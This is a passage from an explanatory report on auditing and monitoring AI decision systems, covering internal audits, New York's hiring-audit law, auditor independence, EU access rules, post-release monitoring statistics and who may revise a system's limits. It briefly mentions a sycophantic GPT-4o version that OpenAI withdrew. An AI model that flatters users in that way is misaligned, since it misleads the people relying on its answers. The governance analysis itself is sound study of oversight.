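5. **Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the principles and, together with the engineers, plan how to reduce the risks. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on. It might delay the screening tool or cancel it.

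Raji and colleagues recommend this work for being "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Its main advantages are that the company can still abandon the product and that later auditors can reconstruct who decided what. Both examples are invented, so they show how the procedure works but not whether it prevents harm.

The procedure also leaves some of the hardest decisions to the company. If the smile detector works less well for older people, Raji and colleagues offer no general rule for how small the gap has to be, nor do they cover how a company should choose which systems to audit. The standard is the company's own list of principles, so a bank that never promised to treat the two districts equally could pass without doing so. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and regard internal audits as one check among several.

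### Following a chain of decisions

Raji and colleagues' auditors follow one product through its development, while Osoba and colleagues want auditors to examine the chain of decisions in which a product is used. The auditor starts by mapping the points where a person or a program makes a decision about someone's case, and the paths between them. The map can be rough, because its purpose is to help find where an outcome comes from.

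In American criminal justice, risk scores can affect detention before trial, sentencing, rehabilitation in prison and parole. In 1994 Virginia became the first state to use such a score in sentencing, with the aim of keeping some low-risk offenders out of prison. An auditor who tests only the sentencing score would miss any feedback loop in the police records that the score is based on.

An invented example shows what a model test can miss. In each of two districts, 1,000 people who would repay a loan start an application. The bank asks for three recent payslips, which people with irregular work often do not have. The model then accepts 90 per cent of these reliable applicants in both districts. Loan officers review the refusals, but they know the North district better and reverse more of its cases.

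| Reliable applicants who | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Start an application | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Finish it | 900 | 700 |
| Get a yes from the model | 810 | 630 |
| Get a yes from an officer after the model refuses | 36 of 90 | 7 of 70 |
| Receive a loan | 846 | 637 |

A reliable person who starts an application has an 85 per cent chance of a loan in North and a 64 per cent chance in South, even though a test of the model finds no difference between the districts. Retraining the model to make it more equal would therefore not narrow the gap. The map shows that South would gain 182 loans if people there could finish their applications as often as people in North, but only 21 if the officers treated both districts as they now treat North.

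This kind of audit is harder than the table suggests. A real auditor does not know which applicants would have repaid, and people who give up over the payslips may leave no record, so someone has to find and interview them. Osoba and colleagues report no completed audit of a whole chain, and they admit that researchers, themselves included, often use the maps only to choose single algorithms to audit. Broader audits have since begun, for instance *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an end-to-end fairness audit of a public employment agency.

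### AstraZeneca's ethics audit

Few accounts describe in detail what happens when a large company goes through an AI audit. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months, sitting in on meetings and interviewing 18 people. AstraZeneca had published ethics principles for data and AI in November 2020, and in the last quarter of 2021 it hired an outside firm to check how far staff had adopted them.

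The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours of work. The auditors reviewed the company's procedures, then studied selected projects in depth through interviews and documents. They did not test any models or examine code or data in detail. One employee told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

Mökander and Floridi defend auditing a company's procedures because it requires less access to secret material and because better procedures can improve systems the company has not built yet. They accept that such an audit cannot verify how a system that keeps learning will affect people over time. At the bank, an audit of this kind could show that the rule for reviewing refusals is sound, but it would provide little evidence of whether the officers read the files.

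The auditors also had trouble finding out which systems there were to audit. Some managers said they did no AI, only statistics of a kind long standard in the industry. AstraZeneca listed examples instead of defining AI. Its rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to different groups in a clinical trial, but not a routine statistical test. The company still had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify projects for close review. This would have made it easy to hide a bad project, though Mökander and Floridi do not suggest that anyone did.

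Some information held by suppliers was also missing. When the auditors asked about one system's training data, an employee said he had tried to get it from the external partner but failed. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies strict rules only to the systems it builds itself, its riskiest projects may move to suppliers. They recommend adding ethical criteria to purchasing. This would help a company of AstraZeneca's size more than a small bank that rents a model on fixed terms.

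The prospect of the audit led managers to talk to their teams about the principles, and business units to set up procedures so that they would have something to show. This is good evidence that an audit can make an organisation pay attention, but Mökander and Floridi deliberately did not try to measure whether any system became fairer or safer. They also disclose, as a possible source of pressure, that AstraZeneca paid for Mökander's doctorate. In his thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), Mökander warns that claiming a system has passed an audit can give a false sense of security while nobody agrees on what such an audit involves.

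### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is a test of whether compulsory audits do better. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have them independently audited every year, publish the results and tell applicants that they use them. The auditor calculates impact ratios. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. The law requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

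*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the largest check on how employers responded to the law. Five months after it took effect, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices for 13 (about 3 per cent). Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use these documents.

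The 95 per cent of employers with no published audit did not necessarily all break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one may need an audit. Some of the 391 employers presumably used no such tool, some may have decided that theirs did not count, and others may have had an audit and kept it to themselves. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

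Employers had a reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for each violation, while a discrimination case could cost far more, and publishing a poor ratio gives lawyers evidence for one. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024 and found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools are fair or that employers with bad results did not publish them.

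The city was not checking compliance closely either. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a commercial guide, the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17. These were cases of "potential" non-compliance, so the state's auditors may not have been able to settle every case either. DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits itself, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to improve.

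New York's law therefore shows that a duty to publish audits can fail if employers decide whether it applies to them and the regulator waits for complaints. Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, because the employers who published nothing can't be observed.

### Audits by ordinary users

Official audits tend to focus on areas the law already covers. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits of decisions by language models concern hiring and child protection, and that auditors commonly judge a disparity by whether it crosses a set threshold. The paper instead samples everyday activities, looks for disparities in them, and examines whether the type of activity and the size of the disparity explain which cases ordinary people consider most important. If they do not, auditors who rank problems by size alone will neglect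 some that matter to the public.

Users can notice harms that no auditor thought to check for. A Spanish-speaking applicant who compares answers with an English-speaking friend may discover within minutes that the bank's assistant has got worse in Spanish. But the applicant sees only a few outputs, and cannot tell whether they are typical or what caused them. The comparison is a good reason for a proper test, which the bank would have to run or allow.

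### How long a result lasts

An audit describes the version that the auditor examined, with the data and users it had at the time. New York addresses this by forbidding the use of a tool unless it has been audited within the past year. A yearly audit suits a tool that changes slowly, but it would almost certainly have missed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI began to withdraw after three days.

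The bank would do better to repeat the audit after any important change, such as a new model, supplier or group of applicants, and at least once a year. It would need a contract that requires its supplier to announce changes, and large suppliers often refuse such terms. This rule would also miss gradual drift, where no single event triggers an audit, so someone has to keep measuring between audits.

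### Criteria that are easy to pass

A system can pass an audit because the criteria don't cover its faults. Local Law 144 covers race and sex but not age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The way an auditor combines the figures can decide the result. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that the city's guidance appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. The invented figures below show what this merging can hide.

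| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Office | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

The tool badly fails the four-fifths test for each job, against women in one and against men in the other, but gets a perfect score when the auditor combines the two jobs. Reporting each job separately avoids this problem, although the ratios for a job with only a dozen applicants will mostly reflect chance.

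Someone other than the audited company should choose the criteria, before anyone has seen the results. Independent researchers did this in a 2018 audit of facial analysis software, in which they published the error rates of three named companies. Raji and Buolamwini reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that all three released new versions within seven months, and that the gaps between groups had narrowed. This is some of the best evidence that a published audit can change a product. However, the researchers used the same photographs when they retested the software, so the companies could have improved on those faces more than on others. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping some test cases secret and replacing them each time.

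### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whose client can hire someone else next year has a reason to be lenient. Hartmann and colleagues mention the danger of "audit washing", in which hired auditors serve their clients' interest in a good report. AstraZeneca's auditors were in this position, and so are auditors in New York City. Under the city's law, they still count as independent if they have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome other than their fee.

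The strongest evidence for a remedy comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories then cut their pollution.

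AI regulators could copy most of this. For example, a city could collect a fee from every employer that uses a hiring tool and assign the auditors itself. Checking the auditors' work would be harder. A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but two competent auditors may choose different measures of fairness and both be right. The regulator would first have to specify which measures to use.

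### Who gets access

Even an honest, well-paid auditor may have no access to a system, or only limited access. With black-box access, auditors can only query the system and observe its outputs, whereas white-box access lets them examine its inner workings. Hartmann and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient, and they are right when auditors need to explain why a system fails or determine whether it contains a fault that ordinary queries would not trigger. But a few thousand queries may be enough to test whether the bank's model treats matched applicants from two districts alike.

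Access also affects which companies get scrutiny. Twitter became the most researched social media platform because outsiders could once collect its data freely, which does not mean it did more harm than its rivals. Auditors of public bodies also have restricted access and often do not have to publish their reports, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025).

The obvious remedy is a legal right of access, and the European Union has created one for some systems but not for others.

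| | Digital Services Act | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU | Systems for uses such as hiring, education, policing and credit |
| Main check | Yearly audit by an independent organisation | Assessment before the system goes on sale, usually by the provider itself |
| After release | The audit is repeated every year | The provider monitors its own system |
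| Access for outside researchers | Vetted researchers can request data | No right to data or models |

Verma and colleagues give a larger role to notified bodies, independent organisations that member states appoint to assess high-risk systems. But the AI Act requires these bodies to assess systems only in some cases, such as certain biometric systems. For most other uses it lists, including credit, the provider assesses its own system. A researcher who suspects that the bank's model is unfair would therefore have no right under the AI Act to examine it, although they could apply for data from a large social network.

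Hartmann and colleagues want the AI Act to give researchers and civil society access to at least high-risk systems, and the Digital Services Act to extend access to campaign groups and investigative journalists. Companies can object that models contain trade secrets and that lending records contain people's private finances. Vetting researchers and letting them work on company premises would address most of these concerns, but it would exclude the users and small groups who might ask the most awkward questions. Even with a right of access under the Digital Services Act, platforms may use their market power to pressure the researchers who depend on them.

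The high-risk rules have also been delayed. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amendment in July moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### Laws and pledges in late 2026

The newest American measures cover developers of the most capable models. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. These audits have the same limitation as AstraZeneca's, because a company can follow its procedures and still release a harmful model. A year is also a long gap between audits for a company that releases several models in that time, unless the auditors examine how it decides on each release.

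Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers who volunteer, in exchange for some protection in lawsuits. That gives developers a reason to take part without a threat of fines, but if they can choose among several certifiers, they will be tempted to choose the most lenient. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. Enrolment would help to expose dishonest auditors, but auditors would still depend on their clients' fees.

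On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk little beyond its reputation. The companies would also presumably hire the auditors themselves, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

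In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to the more unusual step of embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a company could watch how a model changes during training, which an annual visit does not allow. They could also see what the company leaves out of its reports.

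The evaluators might not be independent. Mökander was in a similar position at AstraZeneca, where he attended weekly meetings that an ordinary outsider could not have joined. His doctorate depended on the company's money, and he signed a confidentiality agreement with its auditor. The pledges are also voluntary, so a company could end the arrangement when the evaluators found something serious. The pledges would be much more useful if someone else paid the evaluators, and if the evaluators could publish their findings, or at least report them to a regulator, without the company's permission.

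## Monitoring after release and the power to revise

Embedded evaluators would mostly help during training, but the bank's lending model is more likely to go wrong after release, when its applicants change and the next audit is months away. The bank has to keep measuring the model to notice problems in time, and someone needs the authority to act on the results.

### The monitoring loop

The bank promised to refuse the same share of reliable applicants in both districts. At launch, its model refused 11.7 per cent of them in the district where rents later rose. By the fairness identity, that share reaches 20 per cent if defaults rise while the other error measures stay fixed. Detecting and correcting an increase in that share takes seven steps.

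1. **Choose a measure.** The bank tracks the false positive rate, the share of reliable applicants it refuses, separately for each district.
2. **Set a threshold.** It decides how strong the evidence of a rise must be before anyone has to respond.
3. **Collect outcomes.** It finds out who repaid.
4. **Raise an alert.** The alert goes to someone outside the lending department.
5. **Decide.** A named person works out, by a fixed date, whether the cause is the data, the model, the officers or chance.
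6. **Change the system.** The bank may retrain the model, move a cut-off or have officers read more of the files.
7. **Check the change.** It measures again, for other groups too, because Davis and colleagues found that routine updates to surgical models closed some gaps between patients and left others open.

Software can do much of the first four steps, but the last three need a person with time, money and the authority to overrule the lending department.

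### The Social Responsibility Stack

Otman Basir, an engineer at the University of Waterloo, gives this loop a formal design in *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025). He borrows from control theory, the study of devices such as thermostats that measure their own results and correct them. His design has six layers. Developers first turn each value into measurable constraints, then work out whom the system could affect and how its outputs could feed back into its data. Next, they build safeguards into the model and its interface, and track how far users rely on it. The fifth layer is continuous auditing, and the sixth is governance, where people decide how to respond to alerts.

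A typical constraint is

|FNRᵢ − FNRⱼ| ≤ ε

which means that the false negative rates of any two groups may differ by no more than ε. After release, the auditing layer follows four signals. The thresholds below are Basir's illustrations.

| Signal | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness drift | How far the system's predictions for a group have moved from those at launch | At most 0.05 |
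| Autonomy preservation | The share of decisions that a person meaningfully reviewed or could have overridden or contested | At least 0.80 |
| Cognitive burden | A weighted sum of task-switching, the effort of dealing with explanations, and a standard workload questionnaire | No higher than at the start |
| Explanation clarity | Users' average comprehension score | At least 4 out of 5 |

When a signal crosses its threshold, an operator links the alert to a response:

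Δ: Alert → Action

The action may be a new constraint, which joins the existing set C, or a return to the previous version of the system, Θ:

C(t+1) = C(t) ∪ {new or revised constraints}

Θ(t+1) = Θ(t−1)

A governance board approves the constraints, decides how much risk is acceptable and authorises retraining or a return to an older version. A stakeholder council reports harms and advises on values. A compliance officer keeps the constraints in line with the law, a redress officer handles appeals, and an engineer carries out the board's decisions. Because the board is not always in session, software can take limited actions immediately, such as passing uncertain cases to a person. Basir wants each response to be the smallest that brings the system back within its limits.

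In his main example, software that helps an emergency room decide whom to treat first gets worse for one group of patients while the staff rely on it more. Fairness drift rises above its limit and autonomy falls below 0.80. The board orders a partial return to the earlier model, sends more uncertain cases to clinicians and requires retraining with extra data on the affected group.

Basir invented this case and reports no test of the design on a real system. He published the paper in December 2025 as a preprint under review, and left a working version and its evaluation to future work. He also warns that without trained auditors and clear procedures, an organisation could have all the right instruments and still achieve only "symbolic compliance".

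Some of the signals would miss faults that matter to the bank. Fairness drift compares a system's predictions for a given kind of applicant with its predictions at launch. A frozen model always gives the same prediction for the same application, so this signal stays at zero even if local employers switch to short contracts and the model starts refusing good borrowers. Basir allows other measures and recommends also tracking each group's error rates, which would catch the problem but requires data on outcomes. The autonomy signal depends on "meaningful" review, but the bank's log will record a refusal as reviewed whether or not the officer read the file. Returning to an older model also won't help if the applicants changed rather than the model.

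### How long it takes to notice a change

Suppose the refusal rate for reliable applicants in one district jumps from 11.7 to 20 per cent overnight. The bank compares new cases with the launch rate, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, so that if nothing has changed it gets a false alert one time in twenty. It also wants 80 per cent power, which means noticing a real rise to 20 per cent four times out of five. The number of people it needs is approximately

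n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the launch rate, 0.1167, and p₁ is the new rate, 0.20. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent level and the 80 per cent power. The answer is about 108. All 108 must be people with a confirmed negative outcome, which here means that they did not default, because the false positive rate counts nobody else. At 20 such people a month, the bank waits more than five months.

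The figure changes a good deal with the bank's other choices.

| What the bank wants to do | People needed | Time at 20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a rise from 11.7 to 20 per cent | 108 | 5.4 months |
| Notice a rise from 11.7 to only 15 per cent | 618 | 31 months |
| Notice the rise to 20 per cent when the launch rate is itself an estimate from a sample of equal size | 236 in each sample | 12 months |
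| Watch 20 groups at once, with a stricter test for each to limit false alerts | 221 in each group | 11 months |
| Accept a false alert in one check out of five | 53 | 2.7 months |

Small groups wait longest because the test needs about 108 confirmed cases however large the group is. A group with 100 confirmed cases a month reaches that number in about a month, while a group with two a month takes four and a half years. By the time either group reaches that number, the bank has wrongly refused about nine more of its members than it would have at the launch rate. But someone in the small group who applies in the fourth year still faces the fault, long after the bank could have corrected it for the larger group. Combining several small groups would shorten the wait, though a fault that affected only one of them would be harder to detect.

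If the bank tries to save time by testing each month's figures separately at the 5 per cent level, it has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alert in a year when nothing has changed. Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the bank keeps a running score. With the rates above, each reliable applicant it refuses adds 0.54, and each one it accepts subtracts 0.10. The bank raises an alert if the score reaches 2.77, and concludes that the rate has not risen if the score falls to −1.56. If the rate really is 20 per cent, the test needs an average of about 67 reliable applicants by Wald's approximate formulas, which takes a little over three months. An unlucky run can last longer than the fixed test. If the bank restarts the score after each all-clear, it should also expect a false alert every four or five years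 for each group it watches.

Delayed outcomes do more damage than an inefficient test. If it takes a year to know whether a borrower is repaying, the alert after 108 people comes more than 17 months after the change, and by then the bank has wrongly refused about 29 extra people instead of nine. Basir puts late reporting in the same error term as random noise, but averaging more reports reduces the noise without shortening the delay.

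The bank will never learn some outcomes. If it loses track of half its applicants at random, the wait doubles. A false positive rate is harder to measure because the bank doesn't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Calculated among borrowers alone, the rate would be zero, since none of them were refused, so the bank would have to lend to a random sample of rejected applicants. If it lends to half of them and counts their results double, it needs about 200 reliable applicants, or ten months' worth. If it lends to only one in ten, it needs roughly 930, which takes nearly four years.

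After a repair, the bank also has to check that the rate has come back down. By the same formula, this takes about 124 people, or six more months. With a year's delay in both rounds, nearly three years can pass between the original fault and good evidence that the repair worked. The bank therefore needs signals that do not depend on repayment, such as appeals, changes in the mix of applications, and matched test applications that differ only in the district. None of these measures the promise itself, but the bank can use them to decide within weeks where to look.

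### Post-market monitoring under the EU's AI Act

EU law requires providers to monitor their high-risk AI systems. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, a provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life to check whether it still meets the AI Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must write a monitoring plan, and the Commission must issue guidance and a template for it by 2 September 2027. A bank that already follows EU rules on internal governance can build this work into its existing procedures.

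The article sets no threshold, sample size or interval between checks. Monitoring has to be "proportionate" to the technology and its risks, so a provider might argue that a group with two confirmed cases a month needs no separate analysis. If the bank rents its model, the supplier must monitor it but depends on the bank to share the repayment records. The supplier also checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, so a change in how residents understand fairness would not by itself put the system in breach.

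The delay to the high-risk rules also affects monitoring. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component of a product. The second date was previously 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new schedule applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 72, on monitoring, is in the ninth chapter, but the requirements that providers have to monitor against are in those postponed sections.

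### Changes approved in advance

A developer that finds a fault will want to fix it quickly, while a regulator that accepted one version may have good reason to examine the next. Both the EU and the United States let developers describe certain changes in advance and make them later without repeating the initial assessment.

Under the EU's AI Act, a substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. (CERRE is a think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series.) The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a different operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect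 compliance. Systems that keep learning after release are exempt as long as they stay within limits the provider set in advance. A customer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices, including those that use AI, and can authorise some changes to them in advance. Its current guidance on this is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, which describes the December 2024 version, lists three parts of a plan: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The manufacturer submits the plan with its first application to sell the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined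 Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the manufacturer can then make the authorised changes without a new application. According to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, plans can cover significant changes to devices that came to market by any of the FDA's three main routes, from clearance of devices similar to existing ones to full premarket approval. Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not legally enforceable.

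| Change after release | High-risk system under the AI Act | Medical device with an authorised FDA plan |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer data of the same kind | No new assessment if the provider planned for it and results stay within the stated limits | No new application if the plan covers it and the new version passes the plan's tests |
| A supplier replaces the underlying model | Unclear; depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it | Depends on whether the plan covers it |
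| A customer moves a cut-off using the settings the vendor provides | Unclear; CERRE asks for official guidance | Depends on whether the plan or the original authorisation covers it |
| An unplanned function, such as analysing applicants' videos | Probably a new assessment | A new application if the change is significant |
| A new purpose, such as judging staff for promotion as well as job applicants | A new assessment, unless the first one foresaw it | A new application |

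The two systems are less alike than they look in the table, because an FDA reviewer decides whether to accept a manufacturer's plan, while the provider of a credit model carries out its own assessments under the AI Act, including any "new assessment". CERRE also points out that providers choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that anticipates almost every change will rarely have to repeat it. A useful list of planned changes has to include results that would stop a change, such as a wider gap in error rates between two groups. CERRE's own example of routine maintenance is a company retraining a hiring model on the last twelve months of applications, which it notes may shift the model's performance across demographic groups.

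An authorised change to one system can cause a fault in another. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another, from a different vendor, monitors patients for deterioration afterwards. The second program sets off alarms earlier for patients the first has classed as high-risk. The first vendor then retrains its model on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and the model becomes more accurate for elderly people. The risk classes no longer mean what they did when the second vendor tested its alarms, so the alarms may become less reliable. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification. Article 72 requires providers to consider interactions between systems where relevant, but only the hospital can see the whole chain.

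Both regimes also respond to changes that somebody makes to a system. When the world changes but the model doesn't, there is no modification to assess and no application to file, so the provider may not look at the system again unless its monitoring detects a resulting fault.

### Who may revise, and on what evidence

Governments face the same question about their own rules. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, looked at four prominent frameworks: the EU's AI Act, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, China's interim measures on generative AI, and the October 2023 US executive order on AI. All four can change. The US institute calls its framework a "living document", and the European Commission can amend parts of the AI Act without a new law. But Kolt and colleagues found that none of these mechanisms specifies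 what information should prompt a change. For example, they say it is unclear what the EU would need to learn to add a use to its high-risk list or remove one. The Act does name factors for the Commission to weigh, including harm that has already occurred, but it does not say how much harm would justify changing the list.

Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a defect, since a rule that tries to list every contingency will miss some. They worry more about regulators who wait for complete evidence. In a pandemic, closing borders works best early, when least is known, and may achieve little once the facts are clear. They argue that some AI failures could spread in the same way through connected systems, so that the harm from delay multiplies while the burdens of acting early only add up. Regulators should therefore be willing to act on partial evidence, such as the interim results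 of a safety test.

This argument depends on how the harm grows. The bank's fault leads to fewer than two extra wrongful refusals a month, and another month of delay adds about as much harm as the month before. Delay does much more harm if the bank retrains its model on its own decisions, or if a developer has sold the same model to hundreds of banks. An organisation can also require less evidence for some responses than for others. The test that accepts a false alert in one check out of five needs only 53 people, and an alert from it is enough to justify asking officers to read more files.

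Leaving the evidence open is more dangerous if it is also unclear who decides. Tzeng and Dignum list six groups whose values a system might follow: its direct users, the managers who deploy it, the people its decisions affect, the wider population, vulnerable groups and policymakers. They do not say which group should make the final decision. The bank could assign decisions based on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it, as in this invented scheme.

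| Decision | Who can take it | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Have officers read every refusal in one district for six weeks | The redress officer alone | An alert from the looser test, or a cluster of similar appeals |
| Retrain the model or move a cut-off to restore the agreed standard | The governance board | An alert from the stricter test and a diagnosis of the cause |
| Stop using the model | The board or the regulator | Serious harm or a failed repair, and a fallback that is no worse |
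| Redefine fairness or loosen a limit | The board and a residents' panel, each with a veto | Signs that residents judge the matter differently, and not only that the limit is expensive |

Basir's stakeholder council would have less power than the residents' panel in this scheme, because the council only advises and his governance board makes the decisions. Giving residents a veto also has a drawback, because a panel dominated by better-off residents could block a change that would help poorer applicants. The bank would therefore have to choose the panel's members as carefully as it chooses a sample for a consultation.

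Stopping a system should be easier than loosening its limits, but stopping is not always the cautious choice. If the bank switches off its model, officers will decide alone and may treat the two districts less equally than the model did. In Allegheny County, Rittenhouse and colleagues found a smaller racial gap in investigations after the screening tool was introduced than before. The bank should therefore test how officers decide without the model before it needs to switch the model off.

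An organisation has even less control over a system it rents. The bank can stop using its chat assistant, but only the developer can restore an earlier version of the language model behind it. The AI Act requires an organisation to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and public authorities can order a provider to withdraw one. An applicant can complain or appeal, but cannot stop the system from being used.

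### Easy revision and entrenched limits

Revision should be easy mainly because any standard may turn out to be wrong. If the bank had made "one cut-off for everyone" a permanent rule, residents who now want equal chances for reliable applicants would have no way to get them. Entrenching a value also gives lasting power to whoever happened to take part at the time, which in the Pittsburgh food project would have excluded the people who ate the food.

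The argument for entrenched limits is that the people with the most power to revise a rule are often the people it restrains. A bank may begin to doubt its fairness limit when its profits fall. It has lawyers and data to help it argue that the limit is out of date, and refused applicants have neither. Flexible rules can also be relaxed as easily as tightened. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025 without a vote in Congress, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause by revising its own policy. Both gave reasons, and reasonable people disagree about how good those reasons were. A self-serving revision can go through the same procedure as a justified one and be defended with the same arguments.

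A possible compromise, which van de Poel (2023) proposes in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, is to entrench the ability to correct a system and leave the rest open. He argues that designers cannot foresee everything a learning system will do, partly because they lack knowledge and partly because the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. He also rejects building moral reasoning into machines so that they can supervise themselves, because he thinks nobody is close to being able to do this and the added complexity could produce even more unintended consequences.

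He proposes "meta-values", which limit how a system may evolve. His candidates include reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability. Designers would build them in as fixed constraints that learning could not remove. For reversibility, the system could regularly store copies of itself so that people can restore a version from before a fault appeared. He does not ask for every consequence to be reversible, which would be impossible. Transparency means being able to find out how and why the system changed, rather than being able to explain a single decision.

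Van de Poel leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off his list. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will ever want unfair AI, but what counts as fair depends more on context and is more likely to change than what counts as reversible, so he would keep such values open to revision. He also wants designers to leave people some freedom to use and alter systems in unplanned ways, so that later users can follow their own priorities. He accepts that this invites misuse and that the right amount of freedom varies. For example, making a chainsaw run only when the user presses two switches is worth the loss of freedom because it prevents accidents.

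The proposal deals well with a learning system that drifts from its purpose, but less well with a powerful owner. A constraint in the code binds the software, but the company that wrote the code can replace it, so making the constraint immutable in practice takes a law or contract that somebody else can enforce. Reversibility and adaptability also help an owner who wants to remove a protection. Transparency and accountability make the removal easier to notice, but that helps refused applicants only if a court, regulator or competitor will respond. The meta-values are also not all as stable as van de Poel suggests. Reversibility means much the same everywhere, but people's expectations of transparency have already changed with machine learning.

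Someone who fears discrimination may want more than a right to correct the system later. The bank could let its board tighten a limit by simple majority, but require a year's notice and the consent of the residents' panel to loosen one. This works for a limit on how long the bank keeps rent records, because a shorter period is clearly stricter, but it works badly for fairness, where a change can improve one measure and worsen another. For example, requiring refusals to be equally reliable across groups is neither stricter nor looser than requiring equal error rates.

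Basir's formula has the same problem in an extreme form. The board can add constraints but never remove them, so it could eventually adopt a set that no system can satisfy all at once. He presumably does not intend this, since he also has the board recalibrate thresholds, but his design needs a rule for removing constraints and he does not give one.

Slow amendment is a problem when a limit is plainly doing harm. If the bank's fairness limit blocked emergency loans after a flood, a year's notice would be far too long. Tzeng and Dignum accept that a temporary departure from a value can lead to better results in the long run, but warn that it may be unclear when the departure has become permanent. An expiry date would remove that uncertainty. The board could suspend a limit for three months on its own authority, after which the limit would return automatically unless the residents' panel agreed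 to change it.

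## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model as a test of participation and auditing

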